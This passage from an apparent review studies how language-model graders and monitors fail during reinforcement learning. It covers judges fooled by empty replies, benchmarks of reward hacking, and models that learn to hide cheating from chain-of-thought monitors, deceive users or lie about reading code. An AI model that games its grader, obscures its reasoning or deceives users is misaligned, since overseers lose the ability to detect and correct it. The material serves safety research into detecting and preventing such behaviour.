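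The researchers then tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest data set. On general science questions, one checker accepted 47% of the right answers. The rules could not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for instance.

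Rejections of correct answers became more common as the models being checked got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to write. A checker that was good enough for an earlier model can therefore hold back a stronger one.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to recheck 226,000 responses that a popular checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on one. The most common causes of the mistaken rejections were words in the answer, then formatting, then notation, such as writing an interval where the answer key had an inequality.

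The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were right. It is easy to misread as the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejected, and some later papers come close to making this mistake. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right, and the checker rejects 10% of the right answers and all 150 wrong ones. Then 85 of its 235 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes, even though the false negative rate is only 10%.

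Xu and colleagues also tracked the checker during training on problems chosen for their difficulty. It wrongly rejected about 20% of responses at each step. Early in training, it found no correct answer in half of the groups, while the language models found none in 35%. The other 15% of groups contained correct answers that the checker had rejected, so the model learned nothing from those groups under GRPO.

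Small changes to a checker's settings can greatly change which correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* tested four configurations of common checkers on reference answers rewritten in forms certified as mathematically identical. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

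The same audit found a false positive that a model could learn to exploit. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, presumably because its rounding tolerance grew with the size of the number. This would be harmless for measurements but not for a problem in number theory.

The review gives both error rates for three graders, from which the gap follows:

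| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The first two rows support the usual view that rule-based graders reject too many correct answers and model graders accept too many wrong ones. The third row is an exception, but the researchers tested its grader on wrong answers they made by corrupting right ones, and a model's natural mistakes might be harder to spot.

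### Weak tests, wrong keys and empty theorems

Exact checks also accept answers they shouldn't. A lucky guess on a true-or-false question passes because the answer is right, and whether that counts as a false positive depends on what the developer meant to reward. In one set of logic puzzles, the task was to find a rule that sorts examples into two classes, but the checker tested only whether each example was classified correctly. Trained models learned to list the class of each example instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

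Tests for code leave more room for wrong answers to pass. If a greatest common divisor function is tested only on 1071 and 462, a program that returns 21 for every input passes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered models' scores by up to 28.9%. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from open-source software, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

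How much a grader's flaws matter in training depends on whether the model finds them. In one experiment with weak tests, the training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20, so the tests overstated the model's performance but did it no measurable harm. But when Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that evaluated it, it eventually did so in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems.

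Adding more tests can keep a grader from accepting wrong code repairs but cause it to reject correct ones. When researchers had language models write additional tests for code repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. The review reports that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong. In a sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors. A better checker can't fix these errors because it still marks answers against the key.

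Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or a model has to translate the original problem into that statement and can get it wrong. For example, any claim about every whole number that is both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. They ranged from empty statements like this one, which inflate scores, to statements that no one could prove, which lower them. The kernel was not at fault in these cases. I would still trust an accepted Lean proof far more than any other grader's verdict here, provided that someone has read the statement.

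### Judges that accept a colon

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a failure of model judges by accident while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had learned to write a phrase such as "Thought process:" or "Solution" and stop. The judge kept marking these replies correct, even though it had the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 94% of the outputs became "Thought process:".

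In Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the researchers turned this into an audit. They gave ten replies with no content, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On a set covering many school and university subjects, the judges accepted the following shares:

| Judge | Average over ten replies | Worst reply |
|---|---|---|
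| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Using a larger judge does not reliably protect against grading errors, as the two Qwen models show. Having the judge reason before its verdict, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help either. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped considerably. A plausible explanation is that a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then grades its own solution.

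To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to the training data for a new judge. The new 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the ten replies and agreed with human graders as well as before. This particular weakness can therefore be fixed, but a model trained against the new judge might still learn to exploit another.

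Huang and colleagues trained a small judge to recognise correct answers that rule-based grading had missed, and its accuracy on a fixed set of responses improved. After about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same responses fell. The model was earning rewards with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. It did not visibly hack an untrained version of the judge during the same training, even though that version was less accurate on the fixed set.

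They then tested many judges with 13 kinds of misleading reply. The untrained judge was also vulnerable, so it may have avoided being exploited only because the model in training didn't find the weakness. The judges that were hardest to fool give a verdict directly. Writing out reasoning first gives a misleading reply more text to influence. One direct judge, xVerify-3B, accepted at most about 1% of each main kind of misleading reply, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a training run.

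The two audits found very different error rates for Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted about half of the misleading replies in Zhao and colleagues' table, but no more than 1.3% of any main kind of misleading reply in Huang and colleagues' test. The audits used different questions, misleading replies and instructions for the judge. A judge's error rate evidently depends on the setup, so a developer can't assume that a published rate will apply to their own.

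Newer attacks look for weaknesses in each judge separately. *Checking the Checkers* describes a search through the judge's own likely outputs that pushed the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. The review calls this an upper bound because the search produces text that a model in training might never write. With realistic additions, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. When the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts during training, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A panel of judges helps less than one might hope because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes.

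### How often released models cheat on weak checks

Audits of graders measure the opportunity to cheat, while a separate group of benchmarks measures how often finished models take it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents problems where they could write the expected outputs into the code or edit the test files. A model judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and additional hidden tests found few cases it had missed. So a judge that would be risky as a reward can still be useful as a detector when agents have had no chance to train against it, as was the case here.

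*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that use software tools. The models could take shortcuts such as skipping a required check, working out the answer from nearby files or tampering with the grading function. Closing off these shortcuts cut exploitation by a relative 87.7%, which suggests that much of the problem can be fixed in the environment without changing the model. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, which a grader that receives only the result would not see.

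The most recent figures come from Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
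|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five of their models.

Even the lowest rate isn't negligible for an agent that works all day. If it had 100 opportunities to cheat, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. In its report, Gray Swan makes the same point in general terms and recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

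The ranking warrants some caution because 25 scenarios can include only a limited range of shortcuts, however often Gray Swan repeated each one. A model may also do well because its developer trained it against similar shortcuts, and it might still take an unfamiliar one.

Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. Muse Spark 1.3 was next best at 39%, followed by Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%. Opus cheats much less than Grok and Gemini on both benchmarks, and that conclusion is safer than any single percentage. GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the CheatBench results, so its first place can't be checked against them.

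Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But it sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan's customers placed at both the top and the bottom of the table, so commercial ties alone don't explain the order. Kolter's board seat is a better reason to want another organisation to replicate OpenAI's result.

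These rates also provide little evidence about why a model cheats. A model that cheats in the benchmark may have learned to do so from weak checks in training, but Gray Swan measures only the trained model's behavior.

### Model judges with a reference answer

The smallest step beyond exact matching is to keep the reference answer and have a model decide whether the response agrees with it. In the safest version, a rule-based checker goes first, and the model sees only the answers it rejects.

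Huang and colleagues used an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way while training Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, up from 55.0% with the rules alone, and training took about 26% longer. On general science questions, where the rules missed more correct answers, the advantage grew to 3.6 points.

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers the grading rules have rejected. It added about 6% to the computation needed for training and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from a new benchmark of answers that are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on the other three benchmarks rose or fell by about a point or less. The researchers had also chosen training problems on which the rules were known to fail, so the gain from using TinyV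 with a typical data set would probably be smaller.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also finds that the effect of the grader depends on the data. Training with rules and training with a model judge gave similar results when the answers were mostly numbers from competitions, but a strong judge became important when the answers were more complicated mathematical objects. Using a model judge therefore extends exact checking to answers that are awkward to compare, though each question must still have one right answer.

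### Rubrics and graded proofs

When work has no single right answer, a rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions. A rubric for the patient on blood thinners might give five points for explaining the risk of bleeding, three for suggesting a safer painkiller and two for saying when to seek urgent help. A judge decides which conditions the reply meets, and a reply that meets only the first two earns 8 out of 10. *Escaping the Verifier* describes a version by Gunjal and colleagues in which a strong model writes the rubric for each prompt in advance and another model applies it.

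Each question is easier to answer consistently than "how good is this reply?", and a reader can see where the points came from. But a model can exploit the rubric. A reply could explain the risk of bleeding, then recommend ibuprofen anyway, and still get the first five points. *Checking the Checkers* therefore counts badly chosen criteria as a source of error, as well as wrong verdicts. A penalty for dangerous advice would fix this example, but whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate the problem.

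In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which applies a related idea to mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A trained grader gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor gaps, and 0 if it has a serious flaw. A grader could reach the right score while inventing the flaws it lists, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether those flaws are real. The model that writes the proofs also earns reward for assessing its own work accurately. With a lot of computing power per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult competition for university students.

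Proofs are easier to judge than poems because, unlike poems, they have standards of correctness that experts largely share and flaws that can be pointed out.

### Learning from examples without a verdict

Other methods need an example of good work but no judgment of whether a response is correct. Tang and colleagues, for example, reward reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable. They tested their method on short answers, proofs, and a mixed set of mathematics problems in which a program could check only some of the answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had to discard the problems whose answers the program couldn't check. Their method used all the problems and scored better when the researchers matched answers leniently.

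An advantage of this approach is that it has no judge for a clever phrase to fool. Its weakness is that it uses one reference to represent every good answer. For the patient with the headache, reasoning that leads naturally to the second good reply would earn little reward if the reference were the first.

The other method, from *Escaping the Verifier*, trains a critic alongside the model to tell the model's answers from an expert's. Cai and colleagues reward the model when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. The critic may also declare a tie, which gives both a partial reward. Without that option, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, which would add noise. The same language model plays both roles, and training mixes in old answers so that the critic doesn't forget tricks it has already learned to spot.

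On a broad set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the best alternative that doesn't use a checker by 8.2 points. In poetry writing, for which no checker exists, its win rate against the experts' poems was 19.1 points higher than that of the best alternative. GPT-5 judged which poem was better, so the result shows that the model learned to write poems that another model prefers. It doesn't establish whether human readers would agree.

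## Training experiments: what happens when the reasoning itself is penalised

A model that cheats on a weak check often writes down its plan first, so a developer might have a monitor read every reasoning trace and deduct reward whenever it finds such a plan. But the model can avoid this penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down its plan.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

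Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI and described the results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their models wrote code that had to pass a set of tests, but the tests had loopholes. For instance, a model could make the program exit before all the tests had run. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the ones it was watching. It caught 60% of the instances of two widespread cheats when it saw only the models' actions and outputs, and 95% when it also read the chain of thought.

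The researchers then trained models with the monitor's verdict in the reward. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved. With more of it, they still cheated at a significant rate but hid their intentions in the trace, which is called obfuscated reasoning.

A variation on the earlier filtering example shows why the benefit comes first. Suppose a model cheats openly in 60% of its attempts, works honestly in 39% and cheats without mentioning it in 1%. Honest work passes the tests 40% of the time. Cheating always passes, but the monitor catches 95% of open cheating and cancels its reward. It never catches silent cheating. If the developer repeatedly retrains the model on the attempts that earned a reward, the mix changes like this:

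| Rounds | Open cheating | Honest work | Silent cheating | Share of cheating the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 93% |
| 1 | 15% | 80% | 5% | 71% |
| 2 | 2% | 84% | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Honest work becomes more common at first because the main alternative, open cheating, is now rarely rewarded. Once open cheating has disappeared, the main alternative is silent cheating, which passes more often than honest work does. By round 6, the model cheats more than it did at the start.

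Stopping after round 2 would leave cheating at 16% of attempts, down from 61%, but the monitor would miss cheating in 14% of attempts, up from 4%. Baker and colleagues warn that it is difficult to tell when traces have become obfuscated, so a developer can't count on stopping in time. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", which means keeping strong training pressure off the chain of thought so that it remains useful for catching cheating, and giving up whatever improvement in behaviour or capability that pressure would have brought.

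In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues saw the same sequence in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model was given basic Python problems and could see two of the three tests for each, so it could earn the reward by hard-coding the two expected results. A monitor read its traces and rewarded those that looked honest. Cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model learned to write traces that fooled the monitor, and it went back to cheating. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on some examples of cheating so that it would try both cheating and solving the problems properly, so the experiment is little evidence of how often this would happen unprompted.

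### A clean score can hide a cheating model

The developer in the filtering example would see the monitor's alerts fall in every round, even in rounds when cheating grew. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports this problem in real training runs.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test each. To calculate the penalty, they cut the reasoning trace short, had the model answer from what was left, and measured how often this matched its final answer. The wording of the trace didn't affect the penalty. Responses lost reward if the model settled on its answer unusually early. Their rationale was that a hard-coded result is available from the first word, while a real solution takes some working out.

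In all six runs with this kind of penalty, the median score ended at zero, but between 9% and 94% of responses, depending on the run, still passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, compared with 98% in a run without a monitor. Runs with identical settings differed widely because of the random seed alone. The models that cheated most had learned to start with generic planning and filler, which pushed the exploit past the point where the trace was cut.

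In one version, the run that cheated in 93% of its responses had a lower average score than the two runs that cheated in 9% and 13%. All the scoring methods had passed a test on saved responses before training. A developer who trains against a monitor therefore needs a separate check on behaviour that isn't used in the reward, such as the hidden tests here.

### Rewards that agree with the task and rewards that fight it

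Not every reward for reasoning has these effects. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to sort them before training. They split the reward into a term for the output a and a term for the reasoning c:

reward = R_output(a) + R_reasoning(c)

The two terms can be aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. A coin puzzle shows the difference. A coin starts heads up, ten people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say which side ends up on top. A right answer earns 1 point.

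- An aligned reasoning term might pay a bonus for writing down the coin's position after each person. This also makes a right answer more likely.
- An orthogonal term might pay a bonus for writing in English, which the model can earn whether or not it keeps track of the coin.
- A term in conflict might deduct half a point if the trace ever states which side is up. The model needs that information but loses reward for writing it.

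With the third term, a model that tracks the coin in its trace and answers correctly scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A blind guess avoids the deduction and also averages 0.5. A model that tracks the coin without writing anything down, and is right 70% of the time, averages 0.7. The reward now favours a less accurate model whose trace contains no information about the coin.

Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments included programming problems with conflicting rewards. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, these rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing any discussion of it. This matches what Baker and colleagues saw.

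Developers can sort penalties reliably only if they know what the output term rewards. If the tests for a coding task are sound, a penalty for planning to cheat is harmless, because honest solutions never trigger it and cheating gets no reward. If the tests have a loophole, the same penalty conflicts with the output term. Developers often don't know about the loophole, which is when they most need the reasoning trace. The effect also depends on the model. A model that can't track the coin's state without writing it down can't gain reward by hiding its work, but a more capable successor might be able to.

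Penalties for stated intent are therefore the riskiest kind. Google has accidentally applied one to a model's reasoning. Process rewards for correct steps are usually aligned with the task.

### Shorter traces and traces in one language

A length penalty is harder to classify. It rewards the model for leaving out reasoning that isn't needed for the answer, including some that a monitor may need, but it doesn't reward hiding anything in particular.

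Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of a length penalty on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The penalty cut the model's median trace from 886 tokens to 256, while accuracy on difficult science questions stayed about the same (45% before and 46% after). An AI judge then rated the traces from 0 to 1 on legibility and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.74, but legibility hardly changed (0.97 to 0.96), so a reader would have had no obvious sign that more of the reasoning was missing.

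DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is closer to orthogonal, since it concerns how the model writes and not what it reveals. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward is a simple fraction:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 scores 0.9 if the target language is English. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward. The model performed slightly worse as a result, but DeepSeek kept the change because people prefer readable traces. The small loss suggests that mixing languages helped the model somewhat, and so that the language score conflicted mildly with the rest of the reward.

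GRPO can amplify a small reward like this. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct, seven score 1 for language and one scores 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the mixed-language response an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. On problems that the model always solves, only the reasoning term provides a training signal. The same arithmetic applies to a penalty for stated intent, however small.

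R1's training also included something closer to a penalty on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek graded helpfulness on the final summary alone, to limit interference with the reasoning, but graded safety by checking the entire response, including the reasoning, for risks, biases and harmful content.

### Spillover from penalties on the answer

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) showed that training can obfuscate a model's chain of thought even when graders see only the output, because of two kinds of spillover.

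Training a model to write innocent-looking answers can make its reasoning look more innocent too, because the same parameters produce both.

The second comes from the order of writing. Take a model that cheats, earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if its answer mentions the cheating. After a candid trace, it mentions the cheating in 80% of its answers. After a discreet trace, it does so in 20%. The average rewards are:

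- Candid trace: 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6
- Discreet trace: 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

Training makes discreet traces more common, although no grader has read one.

Each mechanism has its own remedy. Write T for the task reward and D for the deduction on the answer. Ordinary training multiplies both parts of the update by the same total:

(T − D) × ∇log P(c | x) + (T − D) × ∇log P(a | x, c)

Reward targeting removes the deduction from the reasoning part:

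T × ∇log P(c | x) + (T − D) × ∇log P(a | x, c)

The candid and the discreet trace now both get a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour either. But training on the answer still changes parameters that the reasoning depends on. The other remedy, "mind and face", addresses this by using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. Used alone, it doesn't fix the ordering problem, because the deduction still lowers the reward for the traces that led to it.

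### The toy version and its critics

The idea first appeared in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, a 2025 forum post by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-4B a puzzle to solve through a computer terminal, along with a program that checked the answer. They had altered the target answer so that solving the puzzle honestly would always fail the check. The model could pass only by reading the answer in the program's code or tampering with the program.

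When researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning too. The model kept reading the answer from a variable with that name, and its success rate didn't fall. The researchers also used an AI judge to penalise any mention of reading the code. In most of these responses, the model read the code and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't see it.

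Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, listed several caveats in a comment:

- The cheat was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning.
- There was only one task, so the model could learn tricks specific to it.
- The researchers had designed the penalty to cause obfuscation. The judge saw the model's explanation of each command but not the command itself.
- Cheating was the only way to earn the task reward.
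- The judge's score for the reasoning fell only from about 0.32 to 0.13, and the success rate fell by 11 points as well.

He thought the last result could mean that rewards which cause obfuscation make a model less competitive, or that the penalty had actually reduced some of the bad behaviour.

The researchers accepted the caveats but answered the last one with a longer run. After 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000, the judge's score had fallen to 0.05 and the success rate was 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. The loss of performance may therefore only have been due to too little training. They also said they hadn't needed to search for settings that produced the effect. Tomek Korbak, another commenter, expected spillover to shrink in larger models with more training in reasoning, a prediction these experiments couldn't test.

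### Three settings and two remedies

The full paper answers the objection about a single task. It covers three settings, with results averaged over ten runs:

| Setting | What costs the answer reward | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle, Qwen3-8B | Mentioning the checking program or reading its code | The model still gets the answer from the code but mentions this less | Spillover disappears and the reward stays high |
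| Factoring a derivative, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanishes | Most of it returns, at the same reward |
| Questions with a hint, Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | The model still uses the hint but mentions it much less | Mentions return, but the reward falls almost to zero |

The first and third rows show obfuscation, because the model keeps doing something it no longer writes about. The second row doesn't, because the unwanted behaviour there was writing the expanded derivative, and the model stopped writing it. A reader pointed this out, and the researchers agreed that the case shows only that a penalty on answers can change how a model reasons.

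Drori and colleagues say their remedies improve both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. That is accurate for the first two settings. With the hints, each remedy alone kept the reasoning visible to the monitor but reduced reward somewhat, and the two together made the model nearly useless. A company would also have to train and run two models to use "mind and face", a heavy burden for a benefit its customers never see.

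All three settings used fairly small models, and neither cheat needed much written reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models have more trouble evading a monitor when the task requires them to compute in the chain of thought. Spillover is therefore more worrying for a cheat like copying an answer than for a long scheme that the model has to work out in its chain of thought.

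Obfuscation can spread beyond the tasks used in training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) penalised Qwen3 models for admitting to cheating in the summaries that followed their reasoning. The models then began to obscure their cheating when reasoning about tasks they hadn't been trained on. When a user who believed in essential oils asked about first aid for a burn, one model pretended in its reasoning to be unsure of the basics, then chose the oils. The researchers published graphs from the clearest of four runs, so the typical effect was probably weaker.

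A trace can lose its value for monitoring even when the developer penalises nothing in it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. The reward depended only on the answer, yet the model learned to write ordinary-looking mathematics and then submit a negative number. In one example, from a run that also rewarded traces for looking honest, the model concluded in its trace that half of a melting snowball remained, then answered −50. The monitor, which saw only the trace, classified the response as genuine.

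This is probably because the trick needs no reasoning, so the trace still looks like the mathematics the model wrote before. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats a faulty reward as a separate cause of lost monitorability, alongside pressure from monitors and reasoning that leaks into the grading. Fixing the grader is the best protection in such cases, since the trace may not reveal that the grader is faulty.

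### Training models to admit shortcuts

If penalising a model's admissions teaches it to hide them, rewarding them might have the opposite effect. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tested a method called verbalization fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt had influenced it. One such cue was "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", where A was wrong. They then ran reinforcement learning with different cues, which showed which wrong answers would earn a high reward.

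| Preparation before reinforcement learning | How often the model disclosed the cue's influence afterwards | Responses that were undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |
| None | 10% | 88% |
| A method meant to reduce the influence of cues | 1% | 99% |

The fine-tuning alone raised disclosure only from 8% to 42%. The rest of the increase came during reinforcement learning, even though that stage rewarded the model for exploiting the cues. A plausible explanation is that traces disclosing the cues led to the rewarded answer at least as reliably as traces that didn't, so training reinforced disclosure along with exploitation.

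The figures also imply that the method didn't reduce cheating. If a model discloses 94% of its hacks and 6% of all its responses are undisclosed hacks, then nearly every response is a hack. The same calculation gives nearly 100% for the other two rows. The method makes cheating visible, but the developer still has to address it. Trying to train the influence away instead is risky, since the models in the third row ended up exploiting the cues almost every time and almost never said so.

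Fu and colleagues point out that Turpin and colleagues tested their method mainly on cues similar to those in the training data. Their own experiments cover a wider range of influences, including extra evidence, suggested answers, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive. In one of their three methods, one AI call checks whether the answer shows the targeted behaviour, and another checks whether the trace openly attributes that behaviour to the influence. The reward depends on both:

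| | Trace discloses the influence | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not | −2 | 0 |

A model gets 0 points for ignoring an invitation to deceive and 4 points for deceiving and openly explaining it in its trace. This reward is reasonable for an experiment on disclosure, but it would be bad for a product unless something else in training discouraged the deception.

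One example involves a VPN app that is marketed as private but collects user data. According to the prompt, downloads and the product manager's promotion may depend on advertising privacy. The original model rejected the deception in its trace, but its answer advertised privacy anyway. Three monitors read this trace 12 times in total and flagged it once. After training by any of the three methods, the model still advertised privacy, but in its trace it wrote that it was following the instruction to put downloads first. The monitors flagged these traces every time.

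Scoring such results is less simple than it looks, because a model might have given the same answer without the influence. Say a cue raises the rate of a certain answer from 20% to 80%. At least (80 − 20)/80 = 75% of those answers then happened because of the cue. If a monitor flags 60% of the answers, its success on the ones the cue caused could be anywhere between two limits:

- Lowest: (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75 = 47%
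- Highest: 0.60/0.75 = 80%

Earlier evaluations reported only the upper limit. Fu and colleagues calculated two scores, each combining one of the limits with how often the monitor correctly cleared responses that did not show the behaviour. The score based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations of training method, model and monitor, and the score based on the lower limit rose in 26. The largest gain in the upper-limit score was from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100, but several were under one point. They didn't test the trained models with instructions to hide their reasoning.

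### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

To train a model for disclosure, the developer must know what the model ought to disclose. Alternatively, the developer can reward a trace for being informative about the answer, whatever the answer is. This is measured by mutual information, which is how much better the output can be predicted from the prompt and trace together than from the prompt alone.

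Anwar and colleagues estimate it from the group of responses that GRPO samples anyway. For response i, the reward is, before an adjustment for the length of the output:

log P(aᵢ | x, cᵢ) − log (average over k of P(aᵢ | x, cₖ))

The first term is the answer's probability after its own trace, and the second is its average probability across all eight traces in the group. If an answer has a 90% chance after its own trace and a 10% chance after each of the other seven, the average is 20% and the reward is log(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.5. If the answer −50 is equally likely after all eight traces, the reward is zero. The model can raise the reward by writing a trace that leads to the answer it gives.

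Like Yu and colleagues' causal importance, this measure gives no credit for clear working when the model would reach the same answer anyway.

When the researchers added this reward to training with a monitor, the model stopped cheating on the Python problems, where it had earlier learned to fool the monitor. On the mathematics problems with the faulty grader, cheating never took hold. On a third task, translating theorems into Lean, cheating fell but didn't disappear. The method needs no labels marking which responses cheated. On the first two tasks, the monitor was about as accurate as when the researchers used such labels to reward traces that led it to the right verdict.

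Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, then used mutual information to repair models whose traces had already gone bad. They capped the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training would concentrate on the others. They also limited how far the model could change which output follows from a given trace. They started from a model that had learned to cheat on Python problems without admitting it:

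| | Responses that cheat | Responses that pass honestly | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the limit on changes | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Cheating that the monitor missed fell from 85% of responses to about 17% with the full method, and to about 5% without the limit. The limit was still worth having because, with it, the model solved far more problems without cheating and the monitor raised few false alarms. This stage didn't reward passing the tests. Most of the improvement came from the model switching to reasoning that had always led it to correct code, and less came from it disclosing the remaining cheating.

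The method also helped a customer-service model that hid product defects. That model had learned to disguise its reasoning only from training on documents that described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down. After the repair, it denied the defect outright in 24.5% of cases where one existed, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%.

After length training, repairing gpt-oss-120b recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions but reversed about a fifth of the token savings. On AIME problems, repair recovered only 24%. More informative traces are usually longer, so recovering monitorability usually takes more compute.

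A more serious weakness is that a model could in principle earn the reward by encoding its reasoning in a form people can't read, because the reward relies on the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of this.

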